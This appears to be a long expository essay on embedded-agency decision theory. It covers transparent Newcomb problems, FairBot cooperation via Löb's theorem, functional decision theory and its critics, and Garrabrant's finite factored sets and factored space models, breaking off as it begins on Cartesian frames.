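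A predictor can avoid the difficulty by predicting something narrower. In the transparent Newcomb problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Gary Drescher, the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts $1 million in the second box only if she predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing both boxes full*. There is a correct prediction for every agent. A contrary agent would take both full boxes, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. The agent then takes only the empty box and gets nothing. The prediction is still correct, because it was about what the agent would do if it saw both boxes full.

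Garrabrant points out that a prediction the agent can inspect has to leave out some detail. The agent's computation includes the prediction and everything else the agent thinks about, so the prediction cannot reproduce every step of it. A prediction such as "you will take one box" can still be true without listing the agent's thoughts. But leaving out detail doesn't stop an agent from defying a prediction, since a contrary agent can falsify even a one-word prediction. Putting coarse descriptions first therefore helps only with predictions that remain true once the agent has seen them.

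### How two FairBots cooperate

A loop can also have a solution that both agents can find. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that read each other's source code before they play. The simplest cooperative program, CliqueBot, cooperates only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but two CliqueBots that differ by a single space defect against each other. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but two such programs would simulate each other forever unless something stopped them.

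FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. As long as PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots meet, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. Vladimir Slepnev proved that the two cooperate. Let *A* be the statement that FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2, and *B* the statement that FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1. As before, □ means "PA proves that".

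1. By the definition of FairBot, PA proves □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
2. Suppose PA proves "*A* and *B*". Then it proves *A* and it proves *B*.
3. By step 1, *A* and *B* are then both true. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves □(*A* ∧ *B*) → (*A* ∧ *B*).
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves *A* ∧ *B*.
5. Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates.

Löb's theorem led the agent in the five-and-ten problem to take the smaller note, but here it produces the better outcome because each program searches for a proof that the other will cooperate. If each program instead cooperated by default and defected only if it found a proof that the other would defect, both would defect. The argument is the same, with "defects" in place of "cooperates".

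Real programs cannot search forever, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) shows that FairBots with a limit on proof length still cooperate if the limit is high enough. If it is too low for them to complete any proof, they defect. According to the survey *Math for AI safety* (2026), Duclaux and colleagues have since checked this kind of cooperation in Lean 4, a computer system that verifies proofs. The survey adds that supporters of simulation consider their approach more robust and "less mind-bending".

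FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different languages or search for proofs in different formal systems, provided the systems share enough logic. But FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, which is a weakness because it gives up $1,000 with the payoffs of the twin case. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. For this second proof, PrudentBot has to assume that PA is consistent, because otherwise it could not rule out that FairBot would find a false proof that the defector cooperates.

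### Whether each FairBot causes the other to cooperate

The FairBots exchange no signals while they run, so they could swap source code beforehand and then run in separate rooms. If a cosmic ray changed one program's output, the other's would stay the same. But if someone rewrote FairBot 2 to defect and gave FairBot 1 the new code, FairBot 1 would defect too. Each program's action therefore depends on what the other's code provably does.

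In *Saving Time*, Garrabrant wants to say that each agent's cooperation in some sense causes the other's. He could give each agent its own order of events, but he isn't sure which direction to choose, and he thinks the loop is an important part of the case.

In step 1 of the proof, FairBot 1's act depends on □*B*, and FairBot 2's on □*A*. These dependencies form a loop only if we treat *A* (FairBot 1 cooperates) as the same fact as □*A* (PA proves that FairBot 1 cooperates). Both statements are true here, but they describe different things. The proof uses only the programs' definitions, whereas a full record of FairBot 1's run would include every candidate proof it tried and rejected. Garrabrant suggests that the abstract proof of cooperation comes before the detailed runs of both programs. If so, there is no loop, and strictly speaking neither program's cooperation causes the other's, because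 both result from the proof.

### The difference from physical time travel

General relativity allows closed timelike curves, which are paths through space and time that return to their starting point. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* describes a pool ball that falls into a pocket, enters a wormhole and emerges earlier, just in time to knock its younger self into the pocket. Echeverria and colleagues proved that this story is mathematically consistent. Lewis accepted that such loops are possible and held that an event can cause itself through other events, but never directly. Stephen Hawking conjectured that the laws of physics rule out such loops.

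None of the decision problems requires a causal loop. Newcomb's predictor learns about the agent from the agent's earlier state, and Yudkowsky and Soares stress that their one-boxing agent does not believe a signal travels back to the predictor.

The cases also differ in what happens when a loop has no consistent solution. If the older pool ball would always knock the younger one away from the pocket, the story contradicts itself and could not happen. But a contrary agent can exist and hear a prediction, and the prediction will be wrong.

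Lewis also thought that nothing explains why a whole loop of time travel occurs. *Causal Loops and Direct Self-Causation* disputes this, arguing that the loop does have causes because each event in it causes itself and all the others. The FairBots' cooperation has a more ordinary explanation in how they search for proofs and what Löb's theorem implies about that search.

### Separate orders and equilibria

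One could accept that there are many kinds of "before" and "after", such as a physics-first order and an agent-first order. Garrabrant thinks this is correct, and it is enough for the standard Newcomb's problem. It is not enough when the agent sees the prediction before choosing. The agent also knows that the prediction depends on its choice, so both orders matter from a single viewpoint. It also doesn't help with two FairBots, because their situations are symmetrical.

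One could instead keep the loop and look for outcomes consistent with every link in it. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge took this approach to players whose strategies depend on each other's outputs. Barasz and colleagues object that there are often several such fixed points or none, so the approach doesn't give a program a procedure to follow. For example, there are several fixed points if an agent always does what is announced that it will do, and none if it always does something else.

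FairBots avoid both difficulties because they respond to proofs about each other's acts instead of to the acts themselves. Barasz and colleagues show that programs of this general kind always have well-defined, computable acts against one another. An equilibrium shows only which outcomes are possible, so something else, such as a search for proofs, has to select one.

### Functional decision theory's graph

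Yudkowsky and Soares remove the conflict in Newcomb's problem by adding a variable to the causal graph. In functional decision theory (FDT), an agent treats its choice as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. That output is upstream of both the prediction and the act:

```
output of decision function --> prediction --> opaque box --> payoff
output of decision function --> act -----------------------> payoff
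```

$$\text{FDT: } \arg\max_a\, E(U \mid do(\text{output} = a))$$

A CDT agent intervenes on the act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. An FDT agent intervenes on the output of its decision procedure, which changes both the act and the prediction without any loop in the graph. It therefore gives the two choices the same values as an EDT agent does, and takes one box.

FDT differs from EDT when a correlation does not come from the decision function. Two calculators on opposite sides of the world both show 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048 because both compute the same sum. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. If both calculators are also pink, that is a coincidence, and replacing one with a green calculator would not change the colour of the other.

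A case of blackmail illustrates the difference between evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT). An agent has heard a rumour that its house has termites, which would cost it $1,000,000. An honest predictor writes a letter demanding $1,000 and sends it if and only if exactly one of two things is true: the house has no termites and the agent will pay, or it has termites and the agent will refuse. Once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites, so an EDT agent pays. An FDT agent refuses, because its decision affects whether it receives the letter but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 1% and the predictor is always right, a policy of paying costs an average of $990 and prevents no damage.

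FDT can also handle the transparent Newcomb problem. The graph has one variable for the agent's output on seeing a full box and another for its output on seeing an empty one, and the prediction depends on the first. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the agent would take both boxes on seeing an empty one. Leaving the $1,000 on seeing a full box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000 even though it can see the million.

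In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), the philosopher William MacAskill describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death if it takes that box. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because she predicted that the agent would go right. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) goes left, because if its output were "left", there would almost certainly be no bomb. MacAskill thinks that no acceptable theory could recommend certain death to save $100.

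Demski replied that we should judge the agent's policy by the probabilities of the whole set-up, including the cases with no bomb. A policy of going left saves $100 almost every time, so by this measure it is better unless burning to death is at least as bad as losing 10²⁶ dollars. As in counterfactual mugging, the disagreement is about whether an agent should give weight to possibilities that it knows are not real. FDT's graph removes the loop, but it doesn't settle that disagreement.

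### When two processes compute the same function

Drawing FDT's graph also requires knowing which events share the agent's decision function. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows −5 for 2 + 3. The two compute the same function in different notations if the minus sign marks positive numbers in that country, but different functions if it has its usual meaning. MacAskill argues that nothing in the machines determines which description is correct, so nothing determines whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

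A natural reply is that the functions don't have to be identical. If 2 + 3 were 6, the foreign calculator would show −6, so its output depends on the sum under either interpretation. This answers the example but not the broader objection. MacAskill notes that, on most accounts of physical computation, a single process carries out many algorithms at once. If part of the US economy happened to match the agent's function under some interpretation, supposing that the function had a different output would mean supposing a different economy too.

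Many predictors also don't run anything like the agent's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. MacAskill argues that FDT would then treat the correlation as a coincidence and recommend two-boxing, although the case for one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. He adds that one could turn a physical process like the smoking lesion into a predictor in tiny steps, and at some step FDT would suddenly reverse its advice.

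In *FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances*, Demski treats such cases as extra requirements for a theory of logical counterfactuals rather than as reasons to abandon the project. This strategy is reasonable, but it leaves FDT incomplete. *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* observes that little has been said about what a decision algorithm is. Yudkowsky and Soares say that finding the right graph is perhaps FDT's largest open problem. Pearl explained how to infer causal structure from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for dependence on mathematical facts.

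An agent's decision function might have very distant effects. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory (FDT). If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, whereas causal decision theory recommends against it, which would spare him the misery.

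FairBots show another limit of the approach. Two FairBots can run different code and search for proofs in different formal systems, so they don't have to compute the same function. A proof that both programs can find connects their actions.

### Putting coarse descriptions first

Garrabrant's proposal does not require two processes to run the same algorithm. It requires two descriptions of the same thing, such that the refined one determines the coarse one but not the reverse. A full record of an agent's thoughts and movements determines whether it took one box, but "it took one box" leaves most of that record open. In each of his examples, the coarse description comes first:

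| Case | Coarse and earlier | In between | Refined and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planning | Model of the consequences | The act | Actual consequences |
| Newcomb's problem | Model of the act | Filling of the boxes | Actual act |
| Two FairBots | Proof of cooperation | | Full runs of both programs |

This pattern fits all three cases, but only if the earlier model is accurate. If a predictor is right 99% of the time, then in one case out of 100 her model shows the agent taking one box when the agent actually takes both, so the model is not a coarse description of the act. Garrabrant admits to Filan that models are not strictly functions of reality, but says that we never analyse a situation in full detail, and that in a simplified picture of the world it is often useful to treat two things as perfectly matched.

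### Why causal graphs cannot express the proposal

Any theory that includes coarse and refined descriptions has to deal with variables that are functions of one another. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, show why causal graphs have trouble with this. Let *X* be a list of the temperatures in several rooms, *Y* their average, and *Z* the reading on a display that shows the average with some random error:

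$$Y = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} X_i \qquad\quad Z = Y + \text{noise}$$

The obvious graph is *X* → *Y* → *Z*, where *X* is the individual temperatures, *Y* is their average, and *Z* is the display. Once we know the average, learning the individual temperatures doesn't help us predict the display. The graph represents this correctly, because *Y* blocks the only path from *X* to *Z*. Learning the average also doesn't help if we already know the individual temperatures, since we could have calculated it from them. The graph doesn't represent this second fact, because it has an arrow directly from *Y* to *Z*.

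No other causal graph does better, because in any such graph, if *Y* separates *X* from *Z* and *X* separates *Y* from *Z*, then no path of influence connects *Z* to *X* or *Y*. The display would then have to be independent of the temperatures, which it is not.

Methods for learning a causal graph from data usually assume that variables are independent exactly when the graph separates them. Garrabrant especially values this part of Pearl's work because it lets us infer from statistics alone which variables come first. Other parts of Pearl's framework allow deterministic relationships, but Garrabrant says that this inference works much less well when they are present.

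Researchers who study causal abstraction avoid the problem by drawing a separate graph for each level of detail and specifying how one graph translates into another. But Garrabrant needs coarse and refined descriptions in the same ordering, because he wants to say that the coarse one comes before the refined one.

The direction of the arrows is also a problem for Garrabrant, who needs the coarse description to come before the refined one. The temperatures determine their average, so the natural arrow runs from the refined description to the coarse one. In the case of planning, the natural arrow recreates the Go player's loop, which runs from the actual consequences to the model of them, then to the act and back to the consequences.

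Suppose we reverse the arrow, so that a coarse variable *C* comes before a refined variable *R*. We can still add a second coarse variable, *C*′, and calculate it from *R*:

$$C \to R \to C'$$

*C* and *C*′ always have the same value, so adding *C*′ creates no new possibilities. Garrabrant asks what stops us from swapping them. If nothing does, we cannot tell from the graph whether the coarse fact comes before or after the refined one.

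Someone who defines causes by interventions could answer that the copies play different roles. A predictor's note and a later record of the agent's act may contain the same words, but changing the note before the predictor fills the boxes could change their contents, while changing the record could not. This answer works for physical copies but not for a mathematical fact, such as the output of a function, because there is no separate copy of the fact to change.

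Garrabrant told Filan that his deepest disagreement with Pearl may be about what variables are. He thinks a variable is nothing more than the information it carries, so if two variables carry the same information, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third responds to. He therefore gave up causal graphs and looked for a way to define time from information alone.

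## Finite factored sets: deriving time from independence

Garrabrant arrived at a structure called the finite factored set. Pearl's method of inferring causes from data requires someone to choose the variables first, and Garrabrant (2021) argues in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* that much of the result depends on this choice. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason with the wrong variables from then on. Garrabrant instead starts with a finite set of possibilities and considers every question one could ask about them. The four two-bit strings, 00, 01, 10 and 11, are enough to show how this leads to a definition of time.

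### Partitions and factorizations

A partition is a division of the set of possibilities into non-overlapping parts, one for each answer to a question. The four strings have 15 partitions, and three of them do most of the work here:

| Question | Parts |
|---|---|
| *X*: what is the first bit? | {00, 01} and {10, 11} |
| *Y*: what is the second bit? | {00, 10} and {01, 11} |
| *V*: do the bits match? | {00, 11} and {01, 10} |

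The two extremes are the trivial partition, which puts every string in a single part and so gives no information about the string, and *W*, which gives each string its own part and so identifies it. One partition is coarser than another if knowing a string's part in the second always determines its part in the first. For example, *X* is coarser than *W*, but neither *X* nor *Y* is coarser than the other.

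In this theory a variable is just a partition, so two variables that always carry the same information are the same variable and cannot have different places in time.

A factorization is a set of nontrivial partitions such that every combination of answers picks out exactly one possibility. *X* and *Y* form a factorization of the four strings, since "first bit 1, second bit 0" picks out only 10, and each of the other combinations also picks out one string. *X* and *V* form another, with "first bit 1, bits differ" picking out 10. *X* alone is not a factorization, because knowing the first bit leaves two strings. Nor are *X*, *Y* and *V* together, because no string fits "first bit 0, second bit 0, bits differ". The set of four strings has exactly four factorizations: {*X*, *Y*}, {*X*, *V*}, {*Y*, *V*} and {*W*}.

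The name comes from multiplication. The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to give the size of the set, so a set of prime size has only one factorization. Other sets can have a great many: a set of 6 has 61, and a set of 12 has 13,638,241. (The standard online encyclopedia of integer sequences did not list these counts until Garrabrant added them in April 2021.)

A finite factored set is a finite set together with one of its factorizations. Garrabrant told Filan that he mostly thinks of the factors as independent sources of randomness, which makes them different from the variables in a causal graph. If *Y* depends partly on *X*, the factor is the extra randomness that goes into *Y* once *X* is fixed, rather than *Y* itself.

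### History, orthogonality and time

The history of a partition is the smallest set of factors that determines which of its parts holds. Suppose the factors are *X* and *V*. The history of *X* is {*X*} and the history of *V* is {*V*}. The history of *Y* is {*X*, *V*}, because determining the second bit (*Y*) requires knowing both the first bit (*X*) and whether the two match (*V*).

Every question has a single smallest set of factors that settles it, because if two sets *C* and *D* each settle the question, so do the factors they share. Starting from any possibility, we can change all the other factors in two steps. We first change the factors outside *D*, and the answer stays the same because *D* settles it. We then change those in *D* but outside *C*, and the answer stays the same because *C* settles it.

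Two partitions are orthogonal if their histories share no factor. One partition is before another if its history is contained in the other's, and strictly before if the other's history also contains something more. With *h* for history:

$$X \perp Y \iff h(X) \cap h(Y) = \varnothing \qquad\quad X \le Y \iff h(X) \subseteq h(Y)$$

The order therefore depends on the factorization:

| Factors | *h*(*X*) | *h*(*Y*) | *h*(*V*) | Order |
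|---|---|---|---|---|
| *X*, *Y* | *X* | *Y* | *X*, *Y* | *X* and *Y* strictly before *V* |
| *X*, *V* | *X* | *X*, *V* | *V* | *X* and *V* strictly before *Y* |
| *Y*, *V* | *Y*, *V* | *Y* | *V* | *Y* and *V* strictly before *X* |
| *W* | *W* | *W* | *W* | All three simultaneous |

One reason to call this time is that if someone reveals the factors one by one, in any order, they will have revealed all of *X*'s history by the time they finish revealing *Y*'s. The answer to a question may still be known before its whole history is revealed. For example, a single 0 is enough to show that two bits are not both 1. The history includes every factor that might matter, even if it turns out not to.

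In his slides *Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant applies the definition to the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die in discrete steps. Each cell's next state depends on its current state and those of its eight neighbours. If the factors are the starting states of the cells, the history of a cell at step *t* is the square of starting cells within *t* rows and *t* columns of it, which is 9 cells at step 1 and 49 at step 3. One cell's state is strictly before another's exactly when it belongs to an earlier step and an influence spreading one cell per step could reach the other cell in time. The definition therefore puts two events in the same order as their steps if one could affect the other, and leaves all other pairs unordered.

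Being before something is weaker than causing it. Suppose air pressure alone determines the reading on a perfect barometer, while pressure and chance together determine whether there is a storm. The reading is strictly before the storm because the reading and the pressure are the same partition, but moving the needle by hand would not cause a storm. Modeling that intervention requires adding the hand as another factor.

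### Coarse descriptions are never later

*Saving Time* called for a coarse description that can come before a refined one, and the definition of "before" allows this. Any factors that settle the refined question also settle the coarse one. In any factorization, the coarse history is therefore contained in the refined history, so a coarse description is never later than its refinement.

A less detailed description need not be strictly earlier than the full one. With factors *X* and *V*, the first bit is strictly before the whole string *W*, but the second bit has the same history as *W* and is simultaneous with it. Similarly, the average temperature of several rooms depends on every room, so if each room's temperature is a separate factor, the average is no earlier than the full list. Leaving out detail makes a description strictly earlier only if the missing detail depends on factors that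 the description doesn't.

Garrabrant also shows that orthogonality alone is enough to define time. *X* is before *Y* if and only if everything orthogonal to *Y* is orthogonal to *X*:

$$X \le Y \iff \text{for every partition } Z,\;\; Y \perp Z \Rightarrow X \perp Z$$

If *X*'s history is contained in *Y*'s, a partition that shares no factor with *Y* shares none with *X*. Otherwise, some factor is in *X*'s history but not in *Y*'s, and that factor is itself a partition orthogonal to *Y* but not to *X*. Garrabrant thinks this way of understanding time also makes sense outside his theory. It is also useful in practice, because orthogonality shows up in statistics.

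### Conditional orthogonality and the fundamental theorem

Learning one fact can connect others that were separate. Suppose the factors are *X* and *Y*, two independent coin tosses. Once we learn that the coins match, seeing one of them tells us the other. The definition of history given an event *E* therefore has two conditions. It is the smallest set of factors such that

1. within *E*, those factors settle the question; and
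2. taking the values of those factors from one possibility in *E*, and the values of all other factors from another possibility in *E*, always gives a possibility that is also in *E*.

If *E* is "the bits match", it contains only 00 and 11. The set {*X*} then fails the second condition, because combining the first bit of 00 with the second bit of 11 gives 01, which is not in *E*. The histories of *X* and *Y* given *E* are therefore both {*X*, *Y*}. Two partitions are orthogonal given a third, *Z*, if their histories are disjoint given each part of *Z*. The two coins are orthogonal, but not given *V*.

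The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets connects this to probability. A probability distribution respects the factors if the probability of each possibility is the product of the probabilities of its answers to the factors' questions. The theorem states that *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given *Z* exactly when they are conditionally independent given *Z* in *every* distribution that respects the factors. For all parts *x*, *y* and *z*, that means

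$$P(x \cap z)\,P(y \cap z) = P(x \cap y \cap z)\,P(z)$$

The word "every" is essential. Take the factors *X* and *V* again, with *a* for the probability that the first bit is 1 and *m* for the probability that the bits match. The probability that the first bit is 1 *and* the bits match is *am* whatever *a* and *m* are, so *X* and *V* are always independent. *Y* and *V* share a factor, and they are independent only if

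$$am = m\,[\,am + (1-a)(1-m)\,]$$

This holds if and only if *a* is 1/2 or *m* is 0 or 1. Independence that comes from the structure holds however the probabilities change, while accidental independence holds only for particular values.

The proof uses the same idea. Each probability in the theorem's equation is a polynomial in the probabilities of the factors' parts. If the equation holds for every choice of those probabilities, its two sides are the same polynomial. Polynomials, like whole numbers, break down into irreducible pieces in only one way, and each irreducible piece of the polynomial for *z* corresponds to a group of factors that *z* ties together. Garrabrant shows that if the equation holds, each group is irrelevant to *X* or to *Y* given *z*, so no factor can be in both histories.

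### Inferring the order of two variables

Suppose *X* is 1 with probability 0.7, and *Y* differs from *X* with probability 0.2, independently of *X*. We don't know this. We only see a long record of trials, in which the strings occur with these frequencies:

| 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 6% | 14% | 56% |

*X* and *Y* are dependent, since *Y* is 1 in 80% of trials when *X* is 1 and in 20% when *X* is 0. We cannot tell which comes first from a causal graph with only these two variables. An arrow from *X* to *Y* fits the data perfectly. So does an arrow from *Y* to *X*, if *Y* is 1 with probability 0.62 and *X* is 1 with probability about 0.90 when *Y* is 1 and 0.37 when *Y* is 0. A hidden common cause would fit too.

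Garrabrant says that Pearl's approach hides the natural next question, which is whether *X* is independent of whether the two bits match. In this example, *X* is independent of the match, because the bits match in 80% of trials whether *X* is 0 or 1. *Y* is not, because the bits match in about 90% of trials when *Y* is 1 and only 63% when *Y* is 0.

Now treat the independence of *X* and *V* as a sign that they are orthogonal. The order follows in a few steps:

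1. *Y* and *V* together settle *X*, so every factor in *X*'s history is in *Y*'s or in *V*'s.
2. *X* and *V* share no factors, so all of *X*'s history is in *Y*'s.
3. *X* and *Y* together settle *V*, so by the same reasoning all of *V*'s history is in *Y*'s.
4. The bits sometimes match and sometimes don't, so *V*'s history is not empty.
5. *Y*'s history therefore contains all of *X*'s and at least one more factor. *X* is strictly before *Y*.

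The argument holds for any factored set that could lie behind the data, including ones with hidden structure, so *X* and *V* need not be the factors. Garrabrant allows for this by defining a model as a factored set plus a rule that specifies what we would observe in each of its possibilities. Several possibilities may produce the same observation. We can infer that *X* is before *Y* only if this is true in every model that fits the observed orthogonalities.

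The inference is possible because the data are simpler than they had to be. Specifying the probabilities of four strings normally takes three numbers, but here two are enough, 0.7 and 0.2. If *Y* comes first, it takes three numbers, and they have to fit together exactly, by coincidence, to make *X* independent of whether the bits match. For example, if *X* were 1 with probability 0.8 instead of 0.90 when *Y* is 1, the bits would match in 78% of trials with *X* = 1 and 66% of those with *X* = 0, so the independence would be gone.

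The method therefore needs *Y* to make errors at the same rate for both values of *X*. Suppose *Y* gets a 0 wrong 10% of the time and a 1 wrong 30% of the time. The bits then match in 90% of trials when *X* is 0 and 70% when *X* is 1, and no two of *X*, *Y* and *V* are independent. We can infer nothing about the order, even though *Y* still depends on *X*. Garrabrant suggests that one might infer time without any independence if the model has so few free parameters that it permits only a narrow range of distributions. That would not help here, because the model's three parameters, one bias and two error rates, are enough to produce any distribution over the four strings.

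### Longer chains and better concepts

The method can order longer chains as well. Garrabrant adds a third bit, *Z*. In his model, a hidden factor with three values decides whether *Z* copies *Y*, is 0 regardless or is 1 regardless. The model has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 possibilities, but we can observe only the eight strings of three bits. Suppose we find that

- *X* is orthogonal to *V*;
- given *Y*, *Z* is orthogonal to *X* and to *V*;
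- without knowledge of *Y*, *Z* is orthogonal to neither; and
- *Y* does not completely settle *Z*.

Garrabrant proves that *X* is then strictly before *Y*, and *Y* strictly before *Z*, in every model that fits. From the three bits alone, causal graphs cannot distinguish this chain from its reverse, or from a case in which *Y* influences both *X* and *Z*.

An ordering of this kind can also indicate which concepts are basic. The philosopher Nelson Goodman invented predicates such as "grue". In Garrabrant's version, a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either green or blue, and it is grue if it is a green 0 or a blue 1. Number and grueness together determine colour, just as number and colour determine grueness, so neither pair looks more basic on logical grounds. But if number and colour vary independently, and neither is evenly split, then grueness depends on both. By the two-bit argument, number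 and colour are then both strictly before grueness. The data therefore favour the ordinary concepts, without anyone having to assume them at the start.

### Why a probability of one half is misleading

Suppose *X* is a fair coin, and *Y* still differs from it with probability 0.2. The strings 00 and 11 now each occur in 40% of trials, and 01 and 10 each in 10%. As before, *X* is independent of whether the two match, but now *Y* is too. The five steps above then prove that *X* is strictly before *Y*, and the same steps with *X* and *Y* swapped prove that *Y* is strictly before *X*.

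No factored set can behave like this. If *V* shares no factors with *X* and none with *Y*, it shares none with the pair, but the pair determines *V*. At least one of the independences must therefore be accidental, though the contradiction doesn't show which. Garrabrant told Filan that one can check whether a distribution suits the theory by looking for such contradictions.

With two fair, independent coins, *X*, *Y* and *V* are pairwise independent. Garrabrant and colleagues note that a slight bias removes some of this independence. If the first coin lands on 0 in 51% of tosses, the coins match 51% of the time when the second is 0 and 49% when it is 1, so the second coin is no longer independent of whether they match. They say that the first coin is the one that loses this independence, but the first coin stays independent of the match as long as the second is fair. The two coins remain independent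 of each other whatever their biases.

The theory therefore assumes that probabilities are in "general position", meaning that none has a special value that produces accidental independence. Causal inference with graphs relies on a similar assumption. If *a* and *m* were drawn at random from a continuous range, they would almost never equal exactly 1/2. But people and programs often assign a probability of 1/2 because they have no reason to favour either side. Filan observed that the problem is worse for a computer, because it can output only countably many probabilities and assuming general position rules out all of them.

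People also create such coincidences on purpose, to keep messages secret. They can encrypt a message by combining each bit with a random key bit, writing 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. If the key bits are fair, the encrypted text is independent of the message, even though it is computed from the message. An observer who took this independence for orthogonality would wrongly conclude that the message and the encrypted text have no source in common.

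Mathematics may be the most troublesome case for Garrabrant. He had hoped to use a logical inductor's probabilities to infer which mathematical facts depend on which, and so supply the missing account of logical causality. But he expects that inductors will often assign a probability of roughly 1/4 to each of the four combinations of answers to two yes-or-no questions, the same probabilities as for two independent fair coin flips.

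One possible repair is to add symmetries to the factored set, such as a rule that swaps two factors or the two sides of a coin. Probabilities of 1/2 would then be part of the structure instead of an accident. Garrabrant told Filan in 2021 that this was the extension he was most likely to work on himself, but he did not expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged.

### Other limits

Inference from frequencies needs many trials. Garrabrant told Filan that the method makes most sense when one can repeat the same trial "an obnoxious number of times". In the example with a bias of 0.7, about 40 trials are enough for the dependence between *Y* and the match to reach twice its standard error. With a bias of 0.51, it takes about 16,000. More trials can never prove that *X* and the match are exactly independent, only that any dependence is small. An embedded agent that lives through each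 situation once has no repeated trials from which to estimate frequencies, and Garrabrant expects his theory to help such agents in other ways.

The set of possibilities also has to be finite. Suppose a coin is tossed endlessly, and the question is whether only finitely many tosses land heads. The tosses from the hundredth onwards determine the answer, as do those from the millionth onwards, or from any later point. No toss belongs to all of these sets, so there is no smallest set that determines the answer, and the question has no history.

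The fundamental theorem fails for infinite sets too. Ask whether the tosses are all heads, and whether they are all tails. Each question depends on every toss, so they should not count as orthogonal. But if *p*ᵢ is the probability that toss *i* lands heads, the probabilities of *n* heads in a row and *n* tails in a row have the product

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n} p_i\,(1-p_i) \le \left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{n}$$

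which shrinks to zero. In every distribution that respects the factors, at least one of the two outcomes therefore has probability 0, and an event with probability 0 is independent of everything. Garrabrant conjectures that the theorem does hold if there are finitely many factors, even if each has infinitely many parts. He wants an infinite version partly because it might describe continuous time. A causal graph connects each variable to its immediate causes, whereas "before" can hold between two partitions however many others lie between them.

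In 2021 Garrabrant did not know whether a program could always decide, from a list of observed orthogonalities, whether *X* is before *Y* in every model that fits them. The main text of his later paper with colleagues does not address the question. A search through larger and larger models will eventually find a counterexample if there is one, but otherwise it will go on forever, unless someone proves that models above a certain size never make a difference. A program can also search for proofs like the five steps above, but failing to find one so far does not mean none exists.

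### Factored space models

In December 2024, Garrabrant and colleagues restated the theory in the language of statistics. A factored space is a set of possibilities written as a product of separate factors, like the points of a box with one axis for each factor. A factored space model adds a variable representing what we observe. Partitions become random variables, orthogonality becomes "structural independence", and "before" becomes "structural time". The paper gives a new proof of the fundamental theorem and relates the theory to causal graphs in detail.

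Any causal graph can be turned into a factored space model that preserves what the graph represents about independence and order. The model has a factor for each variable and each combination of values its direct causes can take, and that factor fixes the variable's value for that combination. If *X* points to *Y* and both are bits, there are three factors: the value of *X*, the value *Y* takes if *X* is 0, and the value *Y* takes if *X* is 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that two variables from the graph are structurally independent given a third exactly when the graph separates them given that third, and that one variable is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

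The reverse is not true, because some patterns of independence fit a factored space model but no causal graph. The rooms and their noisy display are an example. One factor determines the list of temperatures, and another determines the display's error. Once we know the average, whatever we still don't know about the list depends only on the first factor, and whatever we still don't know about the display depends only on the second. The list and the display are therefore structurally independent given the average. Once we know the list, we also know the average, so the average has an empty history and is structurally independent of the display. Both independences hold in the same model, even though the display depends on the temperatures when we know neither the list nor the average.

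This matters when the causes are not among the measured variables. A photograph, for example, records the brightness of each pixel, but the things that affect one another are objects whose positions are functions of many pixels. Structural independence applies to these functions as directly as to the pixels.

The paper also strengthens the fundamental theorem. In the 2021 version, showing that two variables were structurally independent required them to be independent in every distribution that respects the factors. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that independence throughout some small region of those distributions is enough, because a polynomial that is zero throughout a region is zero everywhere.

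This suggests a test for coincidences. In the example with the fair coin, *X* and *Y* both seemed independent of the match. If we shift the bias of *X* slightly, say from 0.5 to 0.55, *X* stays independent of the match but *Y* does not, which shows that *Y*'s independence was accidental. To run the test, we have to vary the sources of randomness one at a time or find data in which they have varied, so a single record of frequencies is not enough. The theorem also covers only finite sets.

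## Observation, control and counterfactuals in the new frameworks

An agent that knows the order of events still needs to know what it can change, what it can treat as settled, and what would have happened if it had acted differently. Garrabrant worked on the first two questions in 2020, a year before factored sets, using a framework he called Cartesian frames. He later restated much of that work in terms of factored sets and added an answer to the third question.

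### Cartesian frames

A Cartesian frame is a table. Garrabrant (2020), in *Cartesian Frames*, a set of slides, defines it as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a rule that gives one possible world for each pair. If the agent picks option *a* and the environment picks *e*, the result is the world *a* · *e*. His example is an agent deciding whether to carry an umbrella:

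| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Carry it | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Carry it only in rain | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
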